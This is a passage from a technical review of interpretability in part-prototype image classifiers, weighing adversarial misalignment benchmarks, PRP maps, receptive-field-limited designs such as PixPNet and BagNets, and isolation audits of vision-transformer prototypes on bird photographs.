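ProtoPool gains very little. Its best version lowers PLC from 31.8 to 30.0 and PAC from 11.2 to 8.4. Sacha and colleagues suggest that this may be due to its similarity function, which takes the maximum of the map minus its average. An attack on that score can succeed without changing the best match, by making the background resemble the prototype a little more and so raising the average. Making each cell more local would not prevent this.

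ProtoTree improves with masking at a λ of 1. Its PLC falls to 20.7 and its PAC to 1.7, and its accuracy is 82.9 per cent before the attack and 78.0 after. Raising λ to 10 reduces PLC further, to 16.7, but accuracy on unaltered photographs drops to 72.4 per cent. That is ten points below the original model, a large loss for the improvement in the box.

TesNet does best on birds with masking and no alignment loss. Its PLC is 9.0 and its PAC 0.1, with accuracies of 82.6 and 81.5 per cent. Adding the loss at a λ of 10 improves none of these figures and lowers the ordinary accuracy to 79.3 per cent. The loss requires a second pass, which is the part of the remedy that takes the most computation, so anyone using TesNet on birds might as well leave the loss out.

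The mask needs a hard edge. Sacha and colleagues also tried fading the pixels in proportion to the similarity map instead of cutting them off. Without random masking, this made ProtoTree worse than the original on every measure of alignment, with a PLC of 30 to 32 and a PAC of 8 to 11. Perhaps a faded branch is still visible enough for the network to use.

### Fragility or misplaced evidence?

An optimised attack can add up thousands of individually negligible influences. When it does, the benchmark measures how fragile a score is as well as where its evidence lies.

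A made-up linear score shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of pixel values, and every pixel has the value 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The 5,018 pixels inside the box each have a weight of 1. Of the 45,158 pixels outside, half have a weight of 0.01 and half have a weight of −0.01, so their contributions cancel and the score is 2,509. The box holds 92 per cent of the total absolute weight, and most people would call it a good summary.

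If every pixel outside the box moves by 0.4 in the direction that lowers the score, the score falls by 0.4 × 0.01 × 45,158, or about 181, a PAC of 7.2 per cent. ProtoPNet with VGG16 has nearly the same PAC. If each pixel instead moves up or down by 0.4 at random, the changes mostly cancel and the score typically moves by less than 1, or about 0.03 per cent.

The benchmark is still valid, because its definition concerns the worst case. If someone can lower a score by a quarter without changing the box, the score does depend on pixels outside it. This refutes the strict reading of the box, on which the rest of the photograph has no effect. But it is weak evidence of whether the branch in this photograph contributed to this match. A user worried about bias needs to know whether it did, since no one will be making coordinated changes to 45,000 pixels to deceive the network.

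The same doubt applies to the remedy, because training with grey and noisy rectangles probably makes a network less sensitive to disturbances anywhere in the image. A fall in PAC could mean that the evidence has moved into the box or that the network has become harder to disturb. Running the same attack inside the box could distinguish the two. If the inside attack weakened as much as the outside one, the network would have become more robust without becoming more local. The benchmark doesn't include this test or another useful control, random noise of the same size outside the box.

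### The same measurements with PRP maps

Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, changed both the box and the disturbance. They drew the box around the top 5 per cent of pixels in the PRP map rather than in the upsampled heatmap. They added Gaussian noise outside the box, with a standard deviation of 0.05 and no optimisation against the network. They then measured the effect on the five most active prototypes in each photograph.

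They keep two of the measurements by Sacha and colleagues under new names and add several of their own. They use the name "PAC" for a different measurement, the change in the overall level of the similarity map. The most useful addition is the number of steps that the best-matching cell moves in the grid. A move from row 2, column 3 to row 4, column 4 counts as 3 steps. This count distinguishes a real jump in the match from a change in how the box is drawn.

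If PRP marked every pixel that matters, noise elsewhere should have little effect. Schlinge and colleagues tested this on birds with three models that share a ResNet-50 backbone: ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIPNet, which learns its prototypes by matching two altered views of the same patch. PIPNet came closest to this result. ProtoPNet came second, but the location of its matches varied more. They conclude that ProtoPNet's prototypes respond to broader regions than PIPNet's and that PRP does not fully capture those regions. PRP's boxes were least reliable for ProtoPool.

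The procedure is likely to make such omissions for two reasons. The cutoff removes 95 per cent of the map, regardless of how much relevance that part contains. PRP's positive-only rule also assigns no relevance to inputs that lowered a score, although noise in those inputs can still change the score.

The noise is random, so the objection about worst cases applies less to these results, but they still depend partly on how fragile each model is. Schlinge and colleagues also made slight changes to the brightness, contrast and colour of whole photographs, and added noise, blur and JPEG compression. PIPNet was again the most stable, as expected, since it was trained to ignore such changes. Schlinge and colleagues partly attribute ProtoPool's poor result with PRP to its instability in this second test. The ranking of the three models may therefore reflect their robustness as much as the quality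 of the PRP maps.

The movement of the box is also ambiguous, because PRP draws a new map for the noisy photograph and the method itself may be unstable. The results are evidence against treating a PRP box as complete, but they don't show whether it is better or worse than the usual box, because Schlinge and colleagues did not run the test with upsampled heatmaps.

### Good scores without local evidence

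Janusz and colleagues used the benchmark in 2026 to evaluate ProtoQuant. They treat most of the benchmark's measurements as signs of "representational instability", which is a fair description of what an attack measures. With a DeiT-Small vision transformer backbone, ProtoQuant has a PAC of 0.07 and a PRC of 0.23, and its accuracy falls from 85.21 to 84.86 per cent. Its PLC of 20.30 is in the same range as those of the older models. With a convolutional backbone, ConvNeXt-Tiny, its PLC is 11.72 and its PAC is 6.80.

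ProtoQuant's PAC of 0.07 may overstate its robustness, because its score is a softmax, which gives each learned vector a share of a total of 1. Shares near 1 hardly respond to changes in the underlying similarity. With two vectors, if the gap between their exponents shrinks from 10 to 8, the larger share falls by only 0.03 per cent. The small changes in rank and accuracy are better evidence that ProtoQuant is robust.

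InfoDisent, another prototype model in the same comparison, has almost perfect figures for the explanation itself, with a PLC of 0.37 and a PAC of 0.11. Yet 13.66 prototypes overtake the attacked one, and accuracy falls from 83.66 to 67.21 per cent. PLC and PAC are poor guides when quoted on their own, because a user would see the same box with almost the same score before and after the attack, despite the fall in accuracy.

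(Readers should also be careful with the older figures in such tables. ProtoTree's row in the ProtoQuant comparison repeats ProtoPNet's values in every column except PLC. The same mistake appears in a comparison from 2024.)

That earlier comparison comes from *Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-based Vision Transformers* (2024), which introduces ProtoViT. The paper used the benchmark because attention blends information from all patches, so the vector at one position may not describe the patch at that position. With DeiT-Small, ProtoViT has a PLC of 21.68, a PAC of 2.92 and a PRC of 1.28, and its accuracy falls from 85.4 to 82.8 per cent. It does better than ProtoPNet with ResNet34 on all of these measures. Taken at face value, these results would mean that a network that mixes the whole image in every layer is better aligned than a convolutional one.

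A different test by Tomczyk and colleagues makes this hard to believe. When they computed the features of each ProtoViT region from that region's patches alone, accuracy on the birds fell from 82.5 to 0.7 per cent (guessing would give 0.5). They used another backbone, CaiT, and the network had not been trained on isolated patches, so part of the drop may reflect the unfamiliar input. But accuracy could hardly fall this far if the regions contained the evidence ProtoViT needed. A likely explanation is that attention spreads the same information over many patches, so small changes to the pixels outside a box have little effect on the score even though it depends heavily on that part of the image.

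## Limiting the receptive field by design

The alignment loss only encourages a network to ignore the pixels outside the box. A designer can go further and build the network so that those pixels cannot affect the score. Carmichael and colleagues do this because they hold that a map is trustworthy only if it follows from the network's architecture. Upsampling does not meet this standard, because it turns the same scores into the same heatmap regardless of which layers produced them. They also distrust post-hoc explainers, whose results often conflict. But anyone can calculate from the architecture exactly which pixels can affect a given latent cell.

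PixPNet keeps ProtoPNet's prototypes, projection step and max pooling over similarity scores. It limits how much of the image can affect each cell of the feature map, and it changes how the heatmap is drawn from the scores. It also drops the weights of the last layer, so a class score is the sum of the similarity scores of the class's ten prototypes.

### From a cell to its exact pixels

PixPNet's algorithm for receptive fields starts at the photograph, where each pixel's field is the pixel itself. It then goes through the layers in order. For each position in a layer's output, it combines the fields of the input positions used to compute it. At the last layer, this gives the exact block of pixels that can affect each latent cell, including the smaller blocks at the edges of the photograph.

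The algorithm tracks which inputs each layer uses, so it would trace even a transposed grid back to the right pixels. Like any calculation of the nominal receptive field, however, it does not account for the weights.

PixPNet shows the winning cell's whole receptive field instead of a percentile box. This is only useful if the field is small, so Carmichael and colleagues cut the backbone at an earlier layer. To choose the layer, they cut standard networks at several depths each, put a small classifier on top, and trained it for ten epochs on ImageNette, a small subset of ImageNet. They kept the networks with the best accuracy for their field size, looking for a "Goldilocks" zone where the field is about as large as an object part and accuracy is still high.

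One network with a limited receptive field is VGG13, cut after the fourth of its five pooling layers. It produces a 14×14 grid whose cells are 16 pixels apart, and each cell depends on at most 76×76 pixels of the photograph. The receptive field covers 9.7 per cent of the photograph, averaged over all the cells.

### Painting the heatmap

PixPNet starts its heatmap as an image of zeros. It assigns each cell's score to every pixel in that cell's receptive field and keeps the highest score where fields overlap.

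Where receptive fields overlap, Carmichael and colleagues give each pixel the maximum score because the network also takes the maximum. For example, two neighbouring cells in the same row of the VGG13 grid might score 4 and 3, with the first covering pixel columns 50 to 125 and the second covering columns 66 to 141. The columns they share, 66 to 125, get a 4, so the heatmap has a block of 76 columns with the value 4 next to a strip of 16 columns with the value 3. Averaging would give the shared columns 3.5, a score that neither cell has.

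The rule still colours pixels that did not contribute to the match. The strip of 3s belongs only to the second cell, whose score the classifier discards.

In practice, Carmichael and colleagues multiply each score by a Gaussian centred on the field, with a standard deviation equal to the field's longer side, so the values in each block fall off from the centre. If the Gaussian peaks at 1, a score of 4 falls to about 3.5 at the middle of each edge and 3.1 in the corners. The change is hard to see, but it ranks the pixels from the centre outwards, which matters when one tests the map by restoring pixels. Because this ranking comes from the theory of effective receptive fields and not from the particular network's architecture, the map does not quite meet its designers' own standard.

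### The price in accuracy

The table gives PixPNet's accuracy on uncropped bird photographs.

| Backbone and last layer kept | Mean receptive field | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VGG11, fourth pooling layer | 8.3% | 72.9% |
| VGG13, fourth pooling layer | 9.7% | 75.3% |
| VGG16, fourth pooling layer | 15.7% | 76.4% |
| VGG19, fourth pooling layer | 22.8% | 77.1% |
| VGG13, fifth pooling layer | 33.5% | 78.1% |
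| VGG16, fifth pooling layer | 52.5% | 79.8% |
| VGG19, fifth pooling layer | 70.4% | 80.1% |
| ResNeXt, third stage | 100% | 81.8% |

Reducing the receptive field from 52.5 per cent to 9.7 per cent lowers accuracy by 4.4 points. The loss is larger on cars, where accuracy falls by 6.4 points, from 86.4 per cent with a field of 70.4 per cent to 80.1 per cent with a field of 15.8 per cent. The same two backbones differ by only 3.7 points on birds.

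For comparison, ProtoPNet reaches 80.2 per cent accuracy on birds with DenseNet-121. The comparison is somewhat unfair to PixPNet because ProtoPNet used cropped photographs. Carmichael and colleagues also found that ProtoPNet's code uses accuracy on the test photographs to guide training, whereas they set aside part of the training data for that purpose.

The smaller receptive field probably doesn't explain all of the lost accuracy. Cutting a network early also removes layers, and a shallower network may classify worse whatever the size of its receptive field. A ResNet18 cut after its second stage has a field of 15.4 per cent, almost the same as VGG16 in the third row, but its accuracy is only 57.2 per cent.

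### A localised network that sees everything

Carmichael and colleagues describe PixPNet as the only part-prototype network that "truly learns and localizes to prototypical object parts". Their most accurate variant, the ResNeXt, has a mean receptive field of 100 per cent, so every latent cell can depend on every pixel. They object to this same property in earlier networks, yet in their main comparison they credit this variant, but not ProtoPNet, with localising to object parts.

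If every cell's receptive field covers the whole photograph, the painting rule paints the whole photograph for every cell, and the heatmap is a single flat colour. With the Gaussian, the heatmap peaks in the middle of the photograph, wherever the bird is.

VGG16 with all five pooling layers is hardly better. It is the same uncut backbone that ProtoPNet used, and the receptive field of its central cell covers 90 per cent of the photograph, so this PixPNet does not limit the field. The claim of true localisation is reasonable for the variants cut at the fourth pooling layer, which have accuracies of 73 to 77 per cent, but the headline accuracies of about 80 per cent and above come from networks whose receptive fields cover most or all of the image.

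The figures for the ResNeXt variant are also doubtful. In the main comparison, it has a consistency score of 56.4 and a stability score of 64.7 (two measures of how steadily a prototype picks out the same body part). The second table, which reports the heatmap tests, omits it and instead lists a Wide ResNet-50, also cut after its third stage, with a receptive field of 69.9 per cent and an accuracy of 80.1 per cent. The Wide ResNet-50 has exactly the same consistency and stability scores. Two different networks could match on both, but a copying error seems more likely.

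The field of 100 per cent could be right if the ResNeXt has 101 layers, because the field then covers the whole photograph. A 50-layer ResNeXt cut at this point has the same windows and strides as a 50-layer ResNet, so its field is about 70 per cent. The tables list the backbone only as "ResNeXt", so the mismatch might mean that the two rows mix up results from different backbones.

The version that Carmichael and colleagues published at a conference in 2024 has the same figures in both tables, but it changes the claim in the body of the paper from localising to "object parts" to localising to "image parts". The new claim is weaker, since a 76-pixel square is part of an image whether or not it matches a part of a bird. It still does not fit a variant whose cells have receptive fields that cover the entire image.

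### Restoring pixels in PixPNet's order

Carmichael and colleagues used the Relevance Ordering Test to compare the maps. Each entry in the table gives the scaled area under the similarity curve (higher is better), followed by the percentage of pixels needed to recover the original score (lower is better).

| Backbone and last layer kept | PixPNet's map | Upsampled heatmap | PRP |
|---|---|---|---|
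| VGG13, fourth pooling layer | 0.97 / 13.0% | 0.88 / 84.1% | not tested |
| VGG16, fifth pooling layer | 0.90 / 32.0% | 0.82 / 55.5% | not tested |
| Wide ResNet-50, third stage | 0.93 / 13.0% | 0.85 / 39.6% | not tested |
| ResNet18, second stage | 0.98 / 4.1% | 0.88 / 96.8% | 0.95 / 25.4% |
| ResNet50, third stage | 0.58 / 72.8% | 0.42 / 97.8% | 0.34 / 100% |

PixPNet's map has the larger area on all ten backbones tested. The areas show the size of the advantage better than the percentages do. The upsampled heatmap for ResNet18 needs 96.8 per cent of the pixels for a full recovery, but its area of 0.88 means the score is close to its original value for most of the test. A few missing pixels inside the receptive field can delay the last small part of the recovery for a long time.

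The test also favours PixPNet, because restoring the winning cell's whole receptive field must restore its score; no pixel outside the field can affect it. Carmichael and colleagues reason that a faithful map should therefore need no more pixels than the field contains. For VGG13, however, recovery took 13.0 per cent of the photograph, while even a central field covers only 11.5 per cent. The Gaussian may explain the difference, because it lowers the values at the edges of the best cell's field, so the centre of the second-best cell's field can be restored before those edges.

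Carmichael and colleagues confirm that the Gaussian improves the results, especially for large fields. Without it, all the pixels in a field would have the same score, and the test would restore them in an arbitrary order. Some of PixPNet's success therefore comes from the reasonable guess that central pixels matter more. One could also add this guess to an upsampled heatmap.

### The conflict over PRP

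PRP scores higher than the upsampled heatmap on ResNet18, 0.95 to 0.88, which agrees with the tests by Gautam and colleagues. On ResNet50 it scores lower, 0.34 to 0.42, and recovers the original score only once every pixel has been restored.

One possible reason is that the comparison applied PRP to a score it was not designed for. PRP divides a cell's relevance among its channels by a rule that assumes ProtoPNet's squared distance, whereas PixPNet uses the cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between two vectors. Suppose a prototype is (3, 1) and a cell is (6, 2). The vectors point the same way, so the cosine distance is zero. The products of the matching channels are 18 and 2, so the first channel contributes 90 per cent of the similarity. But the squared differences are 9 and 1, and PRP divides relevance in proportion to their reciprocals, so it would give the first channel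 only 10 per cent. If the comparison used PRP's rule unchanged, the map could start from the wrong channels.

This can't be the full explanation, because PRP did well on ResNet18 with the same distance. Depth may add to the problem. Sixt and colleagues found that positive-only rules blur the relevance a little more at every layer, and ResNet50 cut after its third stage has about 40 convolutional layers on its main path, compared with nine for ResNet18 cut after its second. There could also be a fault in PRP's code. Gautam and colleagues used ResNet34, which has the same kind of building block as ResNet18, while ResNet50 has a different kind. Carmichael and colleagues describe the code as hard-coded and difficult to extend.

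The ResNet50 results are also odd. All three maps do badly on it, although the Wide ResNet-50 has a receptive field of the same size and gives 0.93 and 0.85 for the two maps tested on it. Something about the trained ResNet50, such as a high score on random noise, may make the test uninformative.

PRP maps do not always fail on ResNet50. In the deletion test by Xu-Darme and colleagues, PRP clearly beat the heatmap on that backbone for both ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. That test erased only the top 2 per cent of pixels, while the Relevance Ordering Test restores pixels until the whole photograph is back. PRP might be good at finding a few pixels that a match needs but poor at ranking the rest.

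The evidence still favours PRP over upsampling on networks where people have tested both, but it does not justify using PRP on a new backbone without testing it there first. It would help to run both tests on one ResNet50, once with the squared distance and once with the cosine distance.

### Scores for consistency and stability

Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, introduced the consistency and stability scores. For each prototype, they centre a 72×72-pixel box on the peak of the upsampled heatmap and record which annotated body parts fall inside it. A prototype is consistent if the same part, such as the beak, is in the box for at least 80 per cent of the test photographs of its class. The consistency score is the percentage of consistent prototypes. The stability score is the percentage of cases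 in which adding random noise to the photograph leaves the set of parts in the box unchanged.

ProtoPNet's consistency ranges from 15.1 to 31.6 on five backbones, so most of its prototypes move between body parts, at least according to the heatmap. PixPNet scores 66.9 with the cut VGG13. These figures are not directly comparable, because Carmichael and colleagues treat left and right parts as one and don't penalise a prototype for parts that are out of sight. If a prototype's box contains the left wing in half of the photographs and the right wing in another 40 per cent, Huang and colleagues would call it inconsistent, but Carmichael and colleagues would count a wing in 90 per cent of the photographs.

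The comparison between two maps of the same PixPNet is fairer: PixPNet's map scores 66.9 and the upsampled heatmap 48.1. But Carmichael and colleagues centre the window on the midpoint of the localisation box, not on the peak. If a distant second cell stretches the percentile box, the box's midpoint can land between the two cells, where nothing matched. Away from the edges in VGG networks, upsampling puts a cell's score at the centre of its receptive field, so the gap might shrink considerably if both windows were centred on the peak.

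The fixed window causes a more basic problem. Carmichael and colleagues replace PixPNet's receptive field with a window of 72×72 pixels. This makes little difference for the cut VGG13, whose field is 76 pixels wide, but the full VGG16 has a field of 212 pixels, and that variant has the highest consistency of all, 69.5. The score measures whether the middle of the map lands on the same body part each time, not whether that body part produced the match, so a map that always marked the head would get a perfect score for any network.

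Stability tends to be lower with small fields. It is 64.2 for the full VGG19 but 45.0 for the cut VGG13, which is also below the 58.9 listed for ProtoPNet. Carmichael and colleagues call the decrease marginal, which seems an understatement. They acknowledge that the window and the 80 per cent threshold are arbitrary, and that the annotations cover only birds, so a prototype for a branch has no part to match. Others have nevertheless adopted the scores. *Tell me why* (2025), for example, adapts them to FunnyBirds, a dataset with more precise part annotations.

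### The limit of the guarantee

In PixPNet, no pixel outside the winning cell's receptive field can affect that cell's score. Sacha and colleagues' attack would therefore fail against a box drawn around the whole field, because changing pixels outside the box could not lower the maximum score. No training technique or attribution method guarantees this.

The guarantee does not show which pixels inside the field contributed to the match. If a square of 76 pixels contains a woodpecker's head and part of a branch, the match could come from the head, the branch or both. A user who wants to know whether the network recognises birds by their perches can rule out any branch outside the square, but not the one inside it.

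The guarantee is therefore more useful when the receptive field is small. A box around the entire photograph would satisfy it for any network, but the user would not learn which part of the image mattered. One could still use an attribution method or erase pixels within a small field, and any mistake would be confined to that small square.

### Smaller fields in deeper networks

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, had already found a way to shrink the receptive field without removing layers. They replaced many of the 3×3 windows in ResNet-50 with 1×1 windows, which do not widen the field. The resulting networks, called BagNets, use patches 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. A linear classifier scores each patch separately and the network averages the results, so each patch's contribution to the class score can be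 calculated exactly. BagNets have no prototypes, but Brendel and Bethge also noted that the relation between grid and pixels in ordinary heatmaps is unclear.

A BagNet using 33-pixel patches ranks the correct class among its top five guesses for 87.6 per cent of ImageNet photographs, and one using 17-pixel patches does so for 80.5 per cent. Very small patches evidently contain much of what a classifier needs. They can also reveal that a network relies on unexpected cues. For example, BagNets often recognise a tench, a large fish, by the fingers of the person holding it up. The main practical drawback is speed, as a BagNet processes about 155 images a second, compared with 570 for a ResNet-50.

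*This actually looks like that* combines a BagNet with ProtoPNet to detect drusen, small fatty deposits under the retina, in eye scans. Each prototype has a receptive field of 33×33 pixels in a 496×496 scan, less than half a per cent of the area. The model's accuracy is 96.8 per cent, compared with 99.8 per cent for ProtoPNet. An eye specialist confirmed that all five disease prototypes came from areas with drusen.

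The study also masked everything except the five best-matching patches for each prototype, and the network separated healthy from diseased eyes as well as before (an AUC of 0.9918, compared with 0.9916). This is weak evidence because the design nearly guarantees the result. The best patches keep all of their pixels, so their scores cannot change, and the outcome could differ only if masking created better matches elsewhere. A more informative test masked the disease patches as well, which lowered the predicted probability of drusen by 0.42 on average in scans of diseased eyes.

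The small receptive field helps only if the visualization shows the field itself. When ProtoPNet's usual percentile box was drawn for this network, it again surrounded the whole retina, because matches were scattered across the scan.

Huang and colleagues use a softer constraint, training the deep layers so that the pattern of similarities between grid positions resembles the pattern in a shallow layer, where each position has a small effective field. With ResNet34, this raises consistency from 67.5 to 70.6 and accuracy from 83.6 to 84.0 per cent. The nominal field remains as large as before, so the method does not guarantee that each position depends only on nearby pixels.

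### Matching the field to the task

How small the receptive field should be depends on what the user needs to see. In *Delving into the Explainability of Prototype-Based CNN for Biological Cell Analysis* (2024), Blanchard, Delézay and colleagues adapted the field to microscope images of cells from the blood-brain barrier. They had treated some of the cells with TNF-α, an inflammatory protein, and wanted to know how it changed the texture of the cells' internal skeleton.

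One study compared DenseNet-121, whose receptive field is larger than the study's images, with VGG-11, whose receptive field is 150×150 pixels. The usual percentile box covered almost the whole biological cell because the similarity map had scattered peaks. A box the size of VGG-11's receptive field, drawn around the highest peak, contained a single recognisable texture. For DenseNet-121, the same method would have shown the entire image.

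The smaller field reduced accuracy from 83.9 to 77.5 per cent, which Blanchard and colleagues accept as the price of a clearer explanation. They later reached 89.8 per cent by fixing the weights of the last layer, so other design choices can matter as much as the field. (All of these figures understate how well the networks do to some unknown extent. The labels record whether a cell was exposed to the protein, and some exposed cells did not react.)

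Even with the smaller field, one patch was sometimes not enough to tell what a prototype had matched, so Blanchard and colleagues joined the 20 training patches closest to a prototype into a mosaic. The patches for untreated cells had a fairly uniform texture with faint filaments, while those for treated cells were grainier and had more contrast.

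## Encoding each region in isolation: the problem in vision transformers

PixPNet limits how much of the image can affect a latent cell by stopping a convolutional network early, before its small windows combine to cover the whole image. This does not work for a vision transformer, which many newer part-prototype networks use as a backbone, because any part of the image can affect any other from the first layer on.

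### How patches exchange information

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which cuts an image into square patches. A 224×224-pixel image gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches of 16×16 pixels. The network turns each patch into a vector, called a token, and adds another vector that encodes the patch's position. An extra class token, which belongs to no patch, collects information about the whole image.

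The tokens then pass through a stack of blocks. In each block, self-attention computes a weighted sum of information from all the tokens for each token and adds it to that token. The weights are positive and add up to 1. Suppose each token holds a single number: 10 for a bird's head, 5 for a branch and 0 for the sky. If the head token's weights for the three are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, it receives 7 + 1 + 0 = 8 and its new value is 18, of which 1 came from the branch. In the next block, self-attention combines tokens that are already mixtures.

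After one block, every token's nominal receptive field is the entire image. The effective field could still be small if distant patches received tiny weights, but Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that some attention heads attend to most of the image even in the lowest layers, while others attend mostly to nearby patches.

A token's position also guarantees less than a convolutional cell's about which part of the image it represents, because a transformer's attention layers are not built to distinguish neighbouring patches from distant ones. The network has to learn this from the position vectors. A token stays tied to its own patch mainly because each block adds to the token instead of replacing it, but later additions can outweigh the original content.

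*Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing* (Ma, Garg and Lucey, 2026) traces how some background patches in DINOv2, a transformer trained on unlabelled images, come to hold information about the photographed object instead of their own content. In the middle layers, these patches directed up to 40 per cent of their attention to the class token. A few layers later, their vectors had grown to about nine times the usual length. When Ma and colleagues stopped patches from reading the class token, the average length of these vectors fell by 76 per cent, from 523 to 124. That is still more than twice the length of other patches' vectors, so reading the class token is probably not the only cause. A prototype that matched such a patch could be responding to the bird while the heatmap marked the sky.

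*Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) reports a similar mismatch for concepts recovered from a transformer's patch tokens. The concepts reproduced the network's representation well, but their maps were diffuse and did badly in a deletion test.

ProtoViT, introduced in *Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-based Vision Transformers*, treats each output token as the representation of its patch, but subtracts the class token, a summary of the whole image, from every patch token before comparing it with a prototype. This deliberately mixes more information from the whole image into every match, and accuracy drops substantially without the subtraction.

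### The isolation audit

Tomczyk and colleagues call an explanation region-faithful if the classifier computes the evidence it credits to a region from that region alone. The misalignment benchmark looked for violations by disturbing the pixels outside a box, whereas their isolation audit takes the rest of the image away:

1. Find the regions that the trained classifier would show for a photograph.
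2. Run each region through the backbone alone. Its patch tokens keep the class token and any other tokens that belong to no patch, and every other patch token is absent.
3. Let the classifier score the regions by its usual rule, and measure its accuracy.
4. Retrain the last blocks and the final scoring layers on isolated regions, and measure the accuracy again.

Two further measures work with pixels and leave the network intact. Let e(x) be the evidence that the classifier reports for a region of image x. Cross-part conflation is the share of the evidence that changes when the other regions are removed:

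Σ |e(only this region kept) − e(x)| / Σ |e(x)|

Retained evidence is the share that survives when the region itself is removed:

Σ |e(this region removed)| / Σ |e(x)|

Both sums run over all the regions. Suppose a classifier explains a bird by its head and its wing, with these amounts of evidence:

| Region | Whole image | Other region removed | Region itself removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 6 | 4 | 5 |
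| Wing | 4 | 3 | 3 |

The conflation is (2 + 1)/10, or 30 per cent, and the retained evidence is (5 + 3)/10, or 80 per cent. With the head painted over, the classifier still credits the head with 5 of its original 6 points, which it must have obtained from somewhere else. In a region-faithful classifier, removing the wing would leave the head at 6, and removing the head would leave only whatever the blank pixels themselves contribute. (The two percentages need not add up to 100, because attention can copy the same information to several places.)

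### What the audit found on birds

Tomczyk and colleagues applied the audit to six explainable classifiers with transformer backbones. ProtoPFormer adapts ProtoPNet to transformers, and PDiscoFormer learns a fixed set of parts that all classes share. *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* (Zhu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) builds each prototype as the average of a cluster of patch tokens. SOP (sum-of-parts) already encodes its groups of patches separately.

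The table gives accuracy on CUB-200-2011, then the two pixel measures for 200 test photographs with removed pixels set to the mean colour. The last column is the share of the image covered by all the explained regions combined. All figures are percentages.

| Classifier | Original | Isolated | Retrained | Conflation | Retained | Image covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 82.9 | 42.6 | 54.3 | 49.0 | 83.7 | 100.0 |
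| ProtoPFormer | 84.0 | 35.7 | 43.1 | 33.9 | 83.7 | 41.3 |
| ProtoViT | 82.5 | 0.7 | 15.4 | 9.8 | 82.5 | 16.2 |
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8 | 55.9 | 85.1 | 42.8 | 66.0 | 22.6 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 89.2 | 56.6 | 80.3 | 20.7 | 85.6 | 46.2 |
| SOP | 80.5 | 75.5 | 87.9 | 1.7 | 11.6 | 21.1 |

Every classifier except SOP loses at least 32 points when its regions can no longer exchange information. The retained evidence is just as striking. With mean colour, blur or noise as the replacement, these five classifiers keep between 62 and 108 per cent of the evidence for a part whose pixels are gone. (The 108 per cent is PDiscoFormer with blurred parts, which gained evidence on average.)

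Conflation is harder to compare between classifiers. ProtoViT's figure is low, at 9.8 per cent, because its regions cover only 16 per cent of the photograph, so removing the other regions leaves most of the image in place. SOP's figure is low because its groups overlap almost completely, so removing the others takes away few of a group's own pixels.

A high figure for retained evidence could also come from the scoring formula. If a blank image received 80 per cent of a prototype's normal score, the prototype would appear to retain 80 per cent of its evidence even without leakage. Testing each classifier on blank images would show whether this happens. Tomczyk and colleagues kept the formula fixed and trained their own classifier with and without attention between parts. It retains 86.0 per cent of its evidence with full attention and 5.9 per cent with isolated parts, so attention alone can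 produce a high figure.

### Missing evidence or unfamiliar inputs?

Like the deletion tests, the audit may make a network fail simply because the input is strange.

Removing tokens disrupts a model less than blackening pixels does. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) removed patches from ImageNet photographs, blackening them for a ResNet-50 and dropping the tokens for a small vision transformer. With a quarter of the image gone, the ResNet's predictions were largely unrelated to the photograph, while the transformer still chose related classes. Retraining with half of the patches missing changed the ResNet's behaviour a great deal and the transformer's hardly at all. But an average ProtoViT region covers less than 2 per cent of the photograph, so the audit, which encodes each region alone, removes much more of the image than Jain and colleagues did.

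Tomczyk and colleagues reply that encoding the whole photograph as one isolated region gives the published accuracy for ProtoPNet, ProtoViT and the classifier by Zhu and colleagues, so the procedure does not lower accuracy by itself. They add that blocking attention between regions has the same effect as removing tokens. For the pixel measures, retained evidence is high with all three kinds of replacement, so the result does not depend on one unnatural colour.

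Retraining is the most direct response, and the results are mixed. After it, PDiscoFormer is only 3.7 points below its original accuracy, which suggests that unfamiliar inputs caused most of its initial collapse. (PDiscoFormer is usually trained with a frozen backbone, so some of the recovery may come from the additional training.) ProtoPNet remains 28.6 points below its original accuracy, and ProtoViT 67.1. Retraining more of the network did not help in the one case where Tomczyk and colleagues tried it. The classifier by Zhu and colleagues reached 76.8 per cent with all twelve blocks retrained, compared with 80.3 per cent with four.

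When Tomczyk and colleagues replaced ProtoViT's small regions with the larger parts from their own classifier, accuracy after retraining rose from 15.4 to 44.8 per cent. The released version of ProtoViT, trained on photographs cropped to the bird, rose from 19.9 to 68.6 per cent, compared with 86.6 per cent with full attention. The small size of the regions therefore explains much of the fall to 0.7 per cent, but a gap of 18 to 38 points remains even when each region contains a substantial piece of the bird.

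The audit shows that these classifiers depend on information from outside their explained regions, but not how much they depend on it. Tomczyk and colleagues warn against reading the loss of accuracy as a measure of that dependence.

When Tomczyk and colleagues tested the classifier by Zhu and colleagues with a larger backbone, it identified 90.0 per cent of 300 test birds from the isolated background, but only 9.3 per cent from the isolated foreground. The classifier may have put much of the bird in the background, since it sorts the patches itself and a background with no bird in it could hardly distinguish 200 species so well. Tomczyk and colleagues conclude instead that this backbone stores its class evidence in background tokens. In either case, the highlighted foreground would mislead a user.

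### Leakage between parts of the same bird

Evidence can also leak from one part of an object to another, which a check for background bias would miss. Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, tested for this by asking whether the features at a bird's wing also describe its head. (Metonymy is the figure of speech in which a part stands for the whole.)

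They divided each object into parts and trained a linear classifier on the features of one part to predict attributes such as bill shape. Part specificity is the difference in average precision between predicting an attribute from the part it belongs to and predicting it from other parts. If head features predicted head attributes with an average precision of 0.40 and wing features predicted them with 0.38, the specificity would be 0.02.

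A low value can reflect a real correlation between parts rather than leakage, because a bird with a black head often has black wings too. To distinguish the two, Aniraj and colleagues compared two ways of extracting the features. Late masking runs the whole image through the network and then selects the tokens of one part, as part-prototype networks do. Early masking prevents the parts from attending to each other in any layer, so only real correlations can remain.

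| Backbone | Birds: late / early | Faces: late / early |
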